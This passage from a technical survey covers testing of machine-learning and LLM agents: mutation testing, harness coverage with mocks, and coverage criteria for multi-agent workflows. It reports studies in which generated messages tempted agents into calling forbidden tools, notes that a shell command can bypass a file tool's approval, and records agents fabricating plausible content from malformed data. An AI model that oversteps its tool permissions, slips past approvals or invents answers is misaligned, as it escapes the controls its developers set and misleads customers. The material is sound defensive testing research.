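Tambon and colleagues checked whether the result of DeepCrime's statistical test changes when a different group of trained networks is used. They trained 200 copies of an unmutated digit recogniser and 200 copies for each of five amounts of deleted training data. They then drew 20 original networks and 20 others at random, applied the test, and repeated this thousands of times.

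| Training data deleted | Comparisons that gave a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% in the top row are false kills, because both groups came from the same program. Tambon and colleagues treat them as a sign that the test is unreliable, although a test with a p-value limit of 0.05 should produce false alarms at about this rate. The 45% and 47% are more serious, because two teams with the same code, data and tests could easily reach opposite verdicts on these mutants. In the trained networks published with DeepCrime, the mutant with 9.29% of the data deleted counts as killed, but the one with 12.38% deleted, a larger fault, counts as surviving.

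Tambon and colleagues' alternative, *probabilistic mutation testing*, estimates the probability of a kill. It makes 100 random comparisons and counts the kills, k. If all kill probabilities are assumed equally likely at first, the estimate is a Beta(k + 1, 101 − k) distribution. With 45 kills, its mean is 46/102, or about 0.45. The method repeats this on 100 random resamplings of the trained networks and averages the distributions.

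To turn the average into a verdict, it measures how far the distribution is from two ideal ones, for a mutant that the tests never kill and a mutant that they always kill:

R = (distance from "never killed") / (distance from "always killed")

A ratio near 1 is inconclusive, and Tambon and colleagues suggest 1.15 as a cautious minimum for a kill. The mutants with 9.29% and 12.38% of the data deleted both have a ratio of 1.00, so they now get the same inconclusive result. Only the mutant with 30.93% deleted, which has a ratio above 2, counts as killed.

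This makes the verdicts more consistent but requires much more training. The estimates stabilized only with close to 200 trained networks per mutant, ten times as many as DeepCrime uses. The kill probability also depends on the number of networks in each group, so the 45% is partly a result of comparing 20 networks with 20. With larger groups, a small but real difference would reach significance more easily, and the minimum effect size would rule out more of the false kills.

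### Cheaper mutants and real faults

Mutating a trained network avoids retraining, but the results still vary because the tool usually picks the neurons or weights at random. Kim and colleagues twice inverted randomly chosen neurons in the same digit recogniser, and the two mutants' accuracies differed by 44 percentage points. For two other networks, one estimating steering angles and the other gaze direction, the average accuracy of most mutants was still unstable after 100 copies.

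Their tool, MuFF, keeps making copies of a mutant until the average is stable, and discards the mutant if that never happens. It also makes gentler changes. One operator multiplies selected weights by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1, so a weight can shrink but never change sign. MuFF then searches for a value of λ that makes the change just large enough for the tests to detect. It generates mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

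Mutants made before training take longer to produce, but they may be worth the extra time if they resemble real faults more closely. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared mutants made before and after training with real faults from four public collections. Tests that killed the pre-training mutants were significantly better at detecting the corresponding real fault than tests that killed the post-training ones. Even the more realistic mutants are simpler than many real faults. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, while a fault in the collections that *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) examined can involve several.

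Researchers also disagree about whether changing the training data counts as mutation. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021), Panichella and Liem compare training data to a test suite that guides development. On this view, deleting some of the data changes the tests rather than the program. Tambon and colleagues reply that training data is part of the specification because it determines what the network learns. For judging a test set, what these changes are called matters less than whether developers make such mistakes, and DeepCrime's sources show that they do.

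### Reinforcement-learning agents

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, for example while driving a simulated car. Its actions affect what it encounters next, so a test has to follow its behaviour over time, not just compare one answer with a label.

In *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023), Tambon and others built mutation operators for reinforcement-learning agents from existing lists of faults. They tried several definitions of a kill and found that whether a mutant counted as killed could depend on the definition. They also combined operators to make mutants with more than one fault, and some of these mutants had properties useful for testing. In *muPRL* (2024), Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues collected real reinforcement-learning faults from code repositories, sorted them into a taxonomy and derived new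 operators from it.

### Belief-desire-intention agents

Some software agents that long predate language models are *belief-desire-intention* programs, in which the programmer writes down the agent's beliefs, its goals and rules for acting on them. A refund agent might have the rule "if the goal is to refund an order and I believe a manager has approved it, pay". Unlike a trained network, this program is readable text, so a mutation operator could delete the approval condition from this rule. A test with an unapproved refund would kill the mutant.

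In *Mutation Operators for the Goal Agent Language*, Savarimuthu and Winikoff (2013) defined operators for GOAL, one of the languages for writing such agents, to measure whether a test suite is adequate for a given agent program. In *Novice Programmers' Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs*, Winikoff also classified the mistakes in a collection of beginners' programs, which gives some evidence about the faults that GOAL operators should imitate. Other researchers wrote operators for a similar language, Jason, and showed that these operators could reproduce real faults in Jason programs.

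Researchers have also applied *semantic mutation* to Jason and GOAL, which changes how the computer interprets a program without changing the program's text. For example, if several rules apply at once, one version of the language might always use the first and another might pick one at random. A programmer who expects the wrong version can write a faulty agent without making any typing errors. Tests that kill the semantic mutant would reveal the misunderstanding.

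### What fits an LLM agent

The builder of an LLM agent usually rents access to a model and cannot retrain it or edit its weights. Openly available models allow both, but even one training run of a large language model is beyond most builders, and the DeepCrime experiments took 13,400 training runs of small networks. Adding random noise to the weights takes less computation, but it doesn't resemble the mistakes that a builder makes, such as leaving a rule out of the instructions or describing a tool incorrectly. Builders who fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) are a partial exception, since they could create mutants by deleting or mislabeling some of those examples.

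Mutation operators for belief-desire-intention programs fit LLM agents better than operators for trained models do, because they change text that the builder wrote. Replacing an LLM agent's model is similar to semantic mutation, since it leaves the instructions unchanged but may change how the agent interprets them.

The statistical definition of a kill can also apply to LLM agents, with repeated runs in place of repeated trainings, because an agent may act differently each time it runs. Repeating a run takes far less compute than retraining a network. But one agent run may involve dozens of model calls and give a single pass or fail, while each accuracy figure in the digit experiments summarised thousands of labelled images.

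## How well tested is the ordinary code around the model?

Coverage and mutation tools work on an LLM agent's harness as they do on any other program, but tests are hard to repeat because the model's replies vary. Developers therefore replace the model during a test with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns replies written in advance, so that the test takes the same path through the harness every time.

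Coverage and mutation testing therefore still work on the ordinary code around the model, but existing tests score poorly on both. In ten popular open-source agents, the tests ran less than half of the code that handles the model's replies and killed about a third of the mutants in it.

### Making the harness repeatable

Suppose the shop's support agent handles each customer message with this function, which applies the refund rule by calling the ordinary function `decide_refund`:

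```python
def run_turn(messages, order):
    log.info("New turn")
    reply = call_model(messages)
    if reply.tool_call is None:
        return reply.text
    amount = json.loads(reply.tool_call.arguments)["amount"]
    if decide_refund(amount, order.approved) == "refuse":
        return "A manager must approve this refund."
    send_money(order.id, amount)
    return "Refund sent."
```

Three scripted replies cover every branch of `run_turn`. In the first test, the mock model returns plain text. In the second, it requests a refund of 150 dollars on an order without approval, and in the third, a refund of 50 dollars. A second mock replaces `send_money`, so the tests can check for a payment without making one. Mutation testing also works on `run_turn`. If a mutation tool changes `==` to `!=`, the function pays out the 150 dollars and the second test fails, which kills the mutant.

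These tests still miss a likely failure. A real model might request a refund without the amount, which would crash the function, and coverage can't reveal the missing check.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) combines mocks with traces. The agents record each turn of a conversation in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does. The trace has an entry for each significant operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool, and assertions search these entries for the expected action. For example, a test of whether an agent updates a customer's phone number checks that the agent called the update tool with the right number. The check ignores the wording of the agent's answer, so it also works in German or Chinese once the tester has translated the customer's message.

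Mocks can also bring a conversation to the point the tester wants to test. In a test of a driver-assistance agent, scripted replies greet the driver and request a vehicle check. The real model then generates the agent's answers, and the assertions check that the agent looks up free appointments and books one for fitting winter tyres. This saves a lot of trial and error, but the test is only partly repeatable because its result depends on the live model.

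Kohl and colleagues, who work at BMW and Amazon Web Services, also report 96% total coverage for three files of this agent. The total combines statements and branches. The tests ran 135 of the 136 statements but took only 14 of the 20 branches, so branch coverage alone was 70%. In their own projects, Kohl and colleagues found that these methods made failures easier to diagnose and tests quicker to write. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not compare projects with and without the methods.

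Testers can also record real replies instead of writing them by hand. In a talk summarised on Conffab's *Testing GenAI Applications*, Adrian Cole recommends saving the web traffic between the agent and the model's provider, removing any credentials and replaying it in later tests. A recording preserves the format of a real reply, which a handwritten mock may get wrong. A handwritten mock is better for rare situations, such as a refund request with no amount, because the tester doesn't have to wait for the model to produce one.

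Besides the model, some harness code can also cause variation because it depends on the time, for example when it waits before retrying a failed call. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) uses a fake clock for such cases. It also makes deliberate changes to harness code, which is a form of mutation testing.

### What a mock leaves untested

A test that mocks the model cannot show whether the model's decisions are good, because the mock replaces them. In a July 2026 guide, Red Hat describes an agent whose code is correct and passes all its unit tests, but which, once in use, runs a web search whenever a customer says "Hello". Tests with a mocked model do catch mistakes in handling retries, reading the model's replies and assembling prompts.

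The tests mostly can't check the instructions either. If the shop's instructions tell the agent to look up an order before refunding it, a developer could delete that sentence and all three tests of `run_turn` would still pass, because the mock returns the same replies whatever the instructions are.

Red Hat therefore recommends a second set of tests that call the live model. Each test sends the same query several times, eight by default, and passes if the agent chooses the right tools often enough. With a threshold of 85%, the agent must choose correctly in at least seven of the eight runs. These tests cost money and take longer, so Red Hat suggests running them every night and running the mocked tests on every proposed code change.

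### What developers test

Surveys of open-source projects show that developers mostly test the parts they can make repeatable. For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), Hasan, Li and colleagues collected about 127,000 tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them, then sorted a sample of 759 by hand.

| What the test targets | Framework tests (377) | Application tests (382) |
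|---|---|---|
| Tools, parsers, databases and similar resources | 112 | 149 |
| The model | 18 | 19 |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

In earlier machine-learning projects, by comparison, 24% to 30% of the testing effort went into the model. Mocks and other stand-ins appeared in 23.9% of the framework tests and 20.5% of the application tests. Very few tests used methods designed for varying output. DeepEval, a tool in which a language model judges the agent's answer, appeared in only 1.1% of the application tests and none of the framework tests.

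Hasan and colleagues consider this a rational but incomplete response to unpredictable models. They are most worried about the prompts, because a provider can update a model without notice, which may break a prompt that used to work. Their percentages describe tests rather than typical projects, because ten applications contained about 70% of all the application tests and the sample reflects those proportions.

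In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 open-source agents and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them. Tests of security or safety limits, such as whether the agent can open a forbidden website, appeared in 60.5%. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In prompt injection, text on a web page or in a file tricks the agent into following an attacker's instructions.

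These figures show whether a project has a given kind of test, but they don't measure how thorough the tests are. Dai and colleagues describe a gap that is easy to miss in a list of passing tests. In 152 of the 157 projects, the agent could do much the same thing by several routes, such as editing a file with a file tool or with a shell command. A test may confirm that the file tool asks for approval while the shell command can make the same edit without it.

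### Code that depends on the model's output

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the ordinary code is tested in ten open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 GitHub stars and a test suite that the researchers could run.

They paid particular attention to *LLM-dependent harness code*, the part of the harness whose values or execution depend on what the model returns. For an agent A, they define it as

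LDH(A) = {h ∈ H(A) : s →d h for at least one s ∈ S}

where H(A) is the set of statements in the harness, S is the set of statements that call the model, and s →d h means that statement h depends on s, directly or through other statements.

In `run_turn`, the model call is the source. The line that reads the amount has a *data dependence* on it, because the amount comes from the model's reply. The line that returns "A manager must approve this refund." uses no data from the model, but it has a *control dependence* on the call, because it runs only if the model requested a refund that the rule rejects. Both kinds count. The comparison `amount > 100` inside `decide_refund` also counts, since the function receives the amount as an argument. The logging line at the top has neither dependence, so it doesn't count.

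Xiong and colleagues wrote a program to find LLM-dependent code. It starts at every model call and follows dependencies through assignments, function arguments and return values until it finds no new statements. On average, LLM-dependent code made up 22.35% of the lines in an agent's codebase and 31.71% of the branches. Its share of branches is higher because the harness has to check each reply and choose what to do with it.

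The table gives the results for this code, using each project's own tests.

| Agent | Main use | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68.14% | 62.18% | 60.86% |
| OpenClaw | General purpose | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| OpenHands | Fixing software issues | 54.91% | 53.42% | 41.66% |
| Aider | Coding | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
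| Browser Use | Operating a web browser | 28.30% | 25.48% | 25.23% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing software issues | 44.81% | 44.15% | 24.11% |
| PR-Agent | Reviewing code | 27.09% | 25.76% | 16.91% |
| GPT Researcher | Writing research reports | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average | | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

The ordinary code in these projects is not tested much better than the LLM-dependent code, which Xiong and colleagues emphasise gets little attention. Across whole projects, the tests covered an average of 49.48% of lines and 36.84% of branches. The LLM-dependent code had lower line coverage in eight agents but higher branch coverage in six. Developers therefore seem to test it about as thinly as the rest, although it has more decision points where errors can occur.

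Coverage and mutation scores sometimes ranked the agents differently. SWE-agent's tests covered 16 percentage points more of the LLM-dependent lines than Browser Use's tests, yet killed a slightly smaller share of the mutants. Both agents are written in Python, and the same tool, mutmut, made their mutants. Comparisons between languages are less certain because the three agents with the highest scores are written in TypeScript or JavaScript, and a different tool, StrykerJS, made their mutants.

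The undetected mutants fall into two groups that need different remedies. Tests never reached 38.36% of the mutants, so detecting those would take new inputs or new scripted replies. Tests ran another 25.92% but still passed, and for some of these a better assertion would be enough, such as a check that `send_money` received the right amount. Tests killed a little over half of the mutants they reached.

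Some of the surviving mutants must be equivalent mutants. Xiong and colleagues divide by all generated mutants, including equivalent ones, so their scores are somewhat too low. But equivalent mutants can hardly explain an average as low as 33.60%, because more than a third of the mutants were in code that no test ran.

### Which decisions the tests miss

Xiong and colleagues randomly sampled 700 branch conditions from the LLM-dependent code to find out what kind of code the tests were missing. Two people labelled each condition independently and agreed almost completely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.96). The tests exercised every outcome of 25.57% of the conditions and some outcomes of another 24.57%, but never reached the remaining 49.86%.

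The next table groups the conditions by how they make their decision, with an example of each from a refund agent.

| What the condition checks | Example | Conditions | Fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a value is present and has the right structure | Does the refund request include an amount? | 330 | 22.12% |
| A particular value or pattern | Is the requested tool "refund"? | 233 | 30.47% |
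| A size or threshold | Is the conversation too long for the model? | 107 | 18.69% |
| A policy | Do the permissions allow this action? | 30 | 50.00% |

Policy checks did best, probably because a test can make the policy function return yes or no directly. Even so, the tests tried both answers for only half of these checks. Leaving "no" untested is a serious gap because the checks are meant to stop the agent.

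Coverage also depended on the condition's purpose. Tests fully covered 38.18% of the conditions that handle tool requests, but only 17.65% of those that handle error recovery and 14.29% of those that coordinate the agent's steps or its work with other agents. A tool request has a published format, so a developer can easily write a valid one and vary it. To test error recovery, a developer may first have to build a conversation in which several steps succeeded and a later one failed.

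Kimi Code and OpenClaw, which both use mocks extensively, show how much the test setup can matter. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that build a valid model reply for each situation, such as a tool request or the end of a turn. They also have fake models that return whole sequences of replies, and small local servers that imitate the provider. To test a new case, a developer can start from one of these and change a single detail.

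OpenClaw's mocks are more improvised. Before testing a decision deep in the harness, a developer has to work out which components the model's reply passes through, what each one requires and how to make the mocks consistent. Many of OpenClaw's tests therefore cover only the harness's outer layers. Its whole codebase is also about five times as large as Kimi Code's, so the helpers may not explain all of the difference in coverage.

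Kimi Code's tests cover far more of its LLM-dependent code than OpenHands's tests do, even though Kimi Code has 595 tests for 166,000 lines of code and OpenHands has 2,646 for 195,000. The number of tests therefore doesn't explain the difference in coverage.

### Generating the missing tests

Xiong and colleagues call the expectations between these components *agent-harness contracts*. In the refund agent, one contract might require every refund request to contain an order number and an amount. Another might require the result of a tool call to include that call's identifier. A mock that breaks a contract can crash the harness before the code under test runs, or cause a failure that could never occur in real use.

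Their test generator, HarnessTester, looks for LLM-dependent code that no test has run and has a language model write tests for it, repeating the process as coverage grows. It supports the contracts in two ways:

- The prompt tells the model to preserve them, for example by using realistic reply formats and building the conversation history that the code expects.
- A retrieval tool gives the model the exact definition of any class or function it asks for. If the code under test needs an `Action` object, the model can look up the fields that an `Action` must have.

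Xiong and colleagues compared HarnessTester with four general-purpose test generators: CoverUp and TestTailor for Python, and Qodo Cover and TestPilot 2 for TypeScript. Every tool used GPT-5-mini and had two hours per project. HarnessTester raised coverage of LLM-dependent lines by an average of 25.84 percentage points. The best competing tool for each agent raised it by about 15 points.

Without the contract support, HarnessTester's gain fell to about 13 points, so the contracts appear to account for its entire advantage. When Xiong and colleagues removed the two parts separately on OpenHands, the gain in line coverage fell by 43.26% without the prompt guidance and by 37.38% without the retrieval tool.

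HarnessTester also had the largest gain in mutation score on all ten agents, but the size of the gain varied widely. On SWE-agent it raised the score by 43.01 points, compared with 22.15 for CoverUp. OpenClaw has a large codebase, for which the tools had made 46,967 mutants. In two hours of test generation, HarnessTester killed only 185 more of them than the existing tests did, which raised the score by 0.39 points.

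### Finding real bugs

Mutants are artificial, so Xiong and colleagues also collected 250 real bugs that developers had fixed in the LLM-dependent code of the ten agents. They included only bugs that the existing tests had missed. They gave each generator the bug's location, but not the fix or a description of the problem. A generated test counted as a success if it failed on the old version, passed on the fixed one, and a manual review confirmed that it had exposed the same bug.

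| Generator | Bugs found (of 250) | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessTester | 43 | 7 | $77.58 |
| HarnessTester without contract support | 15 | 5 | $64.92 |
| CoverUp or Qodo Cover | 2 | 0 | $21.68 |

Most of the false alarms came from tests that broke a contract or checked for behaviour that the harness had never guaranteed. One test left a required field out of a tool request and then checked that the harness handled the request anyway.

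HarnessTester clearly beat the alternatives, but it still missed 207 of the 250 bugs even with information about where to look. A stronger model might find more than GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model that Xiong and colleagues chose for its low cost.

Xiong and colleagues then ran HarnessTester on the latest versions of the agents, targeting 100 functions in each codebase. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, for $81.64 in model fees. Eleven of the new bugs were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted bug reports. Of the other 77, developers had confirmed 69 and fixed or begun to fix 64 by the time the paper appeared. The researchers inspected every failing test by hand to separate real bugs from false alarms, and the model fees do not include that work.

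One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which saves a history of the agent's actions and is supposed to hide passwords and other secrets in it. The code that hides them handled text, dictionaries and simple lists, but it skipped lists inside other lists. A secret in a table of form entries could therefore end up in the saved file. To expose this, the test had to build a valid action, place it in a valid history, put the secret in a nested list and read the file. CoverUp missed the bug, as did HarnessTester without its contract support.

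### Deciding that testing is enough

According to Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, agents have no widely accepted standard for when a test suite is adequate. They draw on *Tangent*, a study of agent testing that Pan led, which found that developers use rules of their own:

- They test the unusual cases that they or experts in the field can think of.
- They group similar user queries and test some from each group.
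- They read a sample of traces.
- They set a failure rate that they are willing to accept.

Each of these can be sensible for a particular project, but two teams that both call their agents "well tested" may mean very different things. A refund agent that fails 2% of its tests could be making harmless wording mistakes or paying out money without approval. The failure rate also depends on which queries the team chose to test.

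The same study found that only 7% to 8% of tests check qualities such as security, speed and recovery from failures. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' finding that 60.5% of projects have security or safety tests, since a project needs only one such test to count.

Teams could start using coverage and mutation scores for the harness now, because the tools already exist and mocking the model makes the results repeatable. Huo and colleagues argue that agents also need measures of behaviour that code coverage leaves out, including which tools an agent chooses and how it hands work to other agents.

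## What can be covered in a workflow of agents and tools?

Developers define in advance which agents and tools exist and how they connect, even though the model chooses its tools and handoffs anew in each run. A coverage criterion can therefore treat each agent, tool and connection as a test obligation, which gives testers a finite list to cover.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, propose four criteria of this kind and try them on ten workflows. Their generated tests exercised 69% of the permitted connections between agents and tools and 76% of the handoffs. The tests also got agents to attempt 23 tool calls that the workflows did not permit. The criteria are good at revealing untested connections, but a connection can stay untested for several reasons. The results for forbidden tools are also hard to interpret.

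### The workflow graph

Kahani and Bagherzadeh represent a workflow as a graph:

G = (A, T, P, F, H)

A is the set of agents and T is the set of tools. The other three sets contain links:

- P contains the *permitted tool links*, pairs of an agent and a tool that it may call.
- F contains the *forbidden tool links*, pairs of an agent and a tool that it must not call.
- H contains the handoffs, as ordered pairs of agents.

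Every conversation starts with the same entry agent. An agent is *reachable* if zero or more handoffs lead to it from there, and unreachable agents and their links create no obligations. The four criteria require tests to exercise every reachable agent, every permitted link, every forbidden link and every handoff. Each criterion has its own score:

Cov(X, O) = |{o ∈ O : at least one test in X gives evidence of o}| / |O|

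where X is the test suite and O is the criterion's list of obligations. The evidence has to come from the trace. If the list is empty, the score is 1, so a workflow without handoffs automatically has full handoff coverage.

*AgentAssay* (2026) uses a simpler measure, *tool coverage*, which is the number of tools called divided by the number available, regardless of which agent called them. One of the ten workflows, an investment adviser, has 9 tools but 24 permitted links, because several agents share tools. Nine calls could therefore give 100% tool coverage while exercising only 9 of the 24 links.

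### An airline example

OpenAI includes a small airline customer-service workflow among the examples for its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A triage agent receives each request and passes it to a specialist. The FAQ agent looks up answers to common questions, and the seat-booking agent changes seats. Both specialists can pass the conversation back to the triage agent.

The workflow has 13 obligations. Suppose a customer writes, "Please move me to seat 14C. My confirmation number is LX42." If the workflow runs as intended, the triage agent hands the conversation to the seat-booking agent, which calls `update_seat`. The last column shows the coverage from this one test.

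| Criterion | Obligations | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable agents | Triage, FAQ, seat booking | 2 of 3 |
| Permitted tool links | FAQ → `faq_lookup_tool`; seat booking → `update_seat` | 1 of 2 |
| Forbidden tool links | Triage → either tool; FAQ → `update_seat`; seat booking → `faq_lookup_tool` | 0 of 4 |
| Handoffs | Triage → FAQ; triage → seat booking; each specialist → triage | 1 of 4 |

If the customer then asks about baggage, the seat-booking agent should return the conversation to the triage agent, which should pass it to the FAQ agent. If the customer makes another seat request, the FAQ agent should return the conversation to triage. This three-message conversation can cover all nine obligations that don't involve forbidden links. Two separate tests, one about seats and one about baggage, would reach every agent and both permitted links but miss the two handoffs back to triage.

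Handoffs can also set data that later tool calls need. In the example's code, reproduced in AgentOps' *Airline Customer Service Agent*, the handoff to the seat-booking agent fills in a flight number, and `update_seat` fails without it. A test that starts with the seat-booking agent can't check whether the handoff supplies that number.

The trace can record a handoff much as it records a tool call. OpenAI's *Handoffs* describes each handoff as a tool available to the model, with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes another arrangement, in which the main agent calls a specialist as a helper and stays responsible for the final answer. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count both as handoffs, so a handoff can be covered even if the specialist never took over the conversation.

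### Why a forbidden link needs its own test

Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a forbidden link as covered only if the trace contains explicit evidence, such as a refusal, a blocked call or an attempted call. The absence of a call is not enough. A thousand baggage questions would probably never lead the FAQ agent to change a seat, but they would not show what it would do if a customer asked it to.

The experiment is stricter than this definition because it counts only attempted calls. The score therefore ranges from 0% if agents refuse every probe to 100% if they try every forbidden tool, so a higher score is worse. It would be clearer to report separately how many forbidden links the tests probed and how many probes led to an attempted call.

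In the airline code, each agent has a list of tools and a list of handoffs, but no list of forbidden tools. Kahani and Bagherzadeh call an agent-tool pair unspecified if the developer never mentioned it, and such a pair should create no obligation. Yet in all ten workflows, the number of forbidden links equals the number of agents times the number of tools, minus the permitted links. For the airline, that is 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. "Forbidden" therefore seems to mean only that a tool is missing from an agent's list.

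Forbidden links make up 248 of the 403 obligations in the study. Their share grows quickly with workflow size because every new tool adds a link for every agent. In the largest workflow, with 12 agents and 12 tools, they account for 132 of the 167 obligations. A single total for all four criteria would therefore mostly measure how many forbidden links the tests had probed.

An agent normally can't call a tool that is missing from its list, because the harness never offers it to the model. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026), a later study that injects faults into the same ten workflows, instead uses a harness that offers every tool to every agent and blocks the forbidden calls. An attempted forbidden call therefore shows what an agent might do if a developer gave it the wrong tool by mistake. It doesn't show that the original application would have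 allowed the call.

### Turning obligations into tests

An obligation such as "seat booking → `update_seat`" is not yet a test, because someone has to write a message that leads to that call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh automate this in four steps:

1. A program reads the workflow's code, builds the graph and lists the obligations.
2. For each obligation, a language model writes a customer message. It gets different instructions for each criterion. For a permitted link, the message should require the tool, and for a forbidden link it should tempt the agent to overstep.
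3. The harness runs the workflow on the message and records the trace.
4. A program accepts the message if the trace contains the required evidence and the message doesn't name the tool or agent. Otherwise, the language model sees what happened and tries again, up to five attempts in total.

The method does not use the model that writes a message to determine whether the message worked. This is a strength because a message can look suitable and still go to the wrong agent.

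One of their examples is a handoff from a general assistant to a Spanish-speaking one, which should happen when the user prefers Spanish. The first message, written in Spanish, asked for help translating a paragraph. The general assistant answered the first three messages itself, replying in Spanish, then English, then Spanish again. It handed off only after the fourth message, which asked for a reply in Spanish or a connection to someone who could help in Spanish.

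The test suite keeps the fourth message and counts the handoff as covered. But the user had already said in the third message they were more comfortable in Spanish, which meets the condition for the handoff, so a tester checking that rule would have reported a failure. Coverage shows that the handoff can happen, but not that it happens when it should, and rewriting the message until it triggers the handoff can hide a routing fault.

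### Results on ten workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh used GPT-4.1 mini both to write the messages and to run the agents. They replaced the tools with mocks and ran each evaluation once per workflow, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

| Workflow | Agents | Permitted links covered | Handoffs covered | Forbidden calls attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
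| Message filter | 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Social media | 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Deep research (clone) | 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Deep research (ydmitry) | 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Research bot | 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
| Value investment | 4 | 13 of 24 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
| Autopitch | 7 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 36 |
| Financial research | 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 42 |
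| Octagon venture capital | 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 132 |
| Total | 49 | 45 of 65 | 31 of 41 | 23 of 248 |

The paper's abstract and introduction give different totals, 54 of 75 permitted links and 36 of 48 handoffs, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh don't explain why. The smaller totals of 65 links and 41 handoffs are more credible because they match the individual workflows, the overall count of 403 obligations (49 + 65 + 248 + 41), and the later mutation study. Using the larger totals would barely affect the conclusion, since coverage would be 72% instead of 69% for links and 75% instead of 76% for handoffs.

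Coverage depended on the shape of the workflow. In the four workflows where every permitted tool was at most one handoff from the entry agent, the tests covered all seven permitted links. In three workflows where a coordinator chose among several specialists, they covered 19 of 23. The tests missed 20 links in total, 16 of them in the other three workflows.

The forbidden calls were often shortcuts. In one research workflow, an urgent request for sources led the coordinating agent to call the source-gathering tool itself instead of handing the request to the search specialist. In the social media workflow, a request for recent viral posts could lead an agent to search the web, although web search wasn't on its list of allowed tools. Whether such a call is harmful depends on why the tool isn't on the list. An unlisted web search may only bypass the intended division of work, but an unlisted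 call to a payment tool could bypass an approval.

The rate also varies widely between workflows. It is 9.3% overall and 14.7% (17 of 116) without the Octagon workflow, which has more than half of the forbidden links but only six of the attempts.

The count of 23 may also be too low. One airline probe was supposed to make the seat-booking agent call the lookup tool, but the triage agent attempted the call instead. Both links are among the workflow's four forbidden ones. Kahani and Bagherzadeh list the attempt as "off-target" and still report zero of four, because they count an attempt only if the targeted agent makes it.

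They also ran two small experiments on the airline workflow. In the first, they gave the message-writing model a loose prompt about routing and then a strict one. Both prompts covered both permitted links in two calls, so the experiment could not reveal a difference between them.

In the second experiment, the tools returned either an error or malformed data. A run passed if the agent attempted the call, didn't crash, gave a substantial answer and didn't show the customer the raw error marker. All four runs passed, even though the agent sometimes turned malformed data into plausible-looking content. A run that counts as robust could therefore give a customer a made-up answer.

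### What an uncovered link can mean

An uncovered link, like an uncovered branch in ordinary code, may be untested or unreachable. It may also be a link that the model could use but does not select.

The message may be too weak. If Kahani and Bagherzadeh had allowed three attempts instead of five, the Spanish handoff would have stayed uncovered. Links behind two or more handoffs are especially hard to cover because one message has to influence several decisions in a row.

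The model may also take another route. Several misses occurred when two specialists had similar roles and the coordinator chose the other one. A better message might solve this, but the developer may instead need to clarify the agents' descriptions or merge the agents.

Other links may not work at all. In the investment workflow, the program that built the graph had listed some handoff-like objects as permitted tools, but the harness could not call them as ordinary functions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh attribute many of that workflow's 11 missed links to this problem. Excluding the investment workflow raises coverage of permitted links from 69% to 78%.

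A mock of the model can help separate these causes. If a scripted reply requests the tool and the harness runs it, the link works, and the problem is the message or the model's choice. If the scripted request fails, no customer message can cover the link, and the developer should repair it or remove it from the list. Testers may not find a message that covers a working link, but their failed attempts don't prove that no such message exists.

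### Other ways to build the list

The workflow graph includes only what the developer declared. Huo and colleagues suggest also covering memory states and effects on the agent's environment, which the graph omits. Two other approaches use a language model to find undeclared behaviour.

*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to read a system's code and prompts and list the tasks each agent can perform and the valid orders in which agents can act. A model also matches execution traces to these lists. On 16 applications built with AutoGen, a Microsoft toolkit for multi-agent systems, FLARE's tests covered an average of 91.4% of the listed behaviours within agents.

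The list also includes three kinds of misbehaviour: repeated empty replies, pointless loops and drifting off task. As with attempted forbidden calls, tests can cover these only if the system misbehaves. With them excluded, both FLARE and LLM-Fuzzer, an older tool designed to provoke harmful output, reached 100% coverage in every application. The criterion therefore couldn't distinguish between the two tools on these applications.

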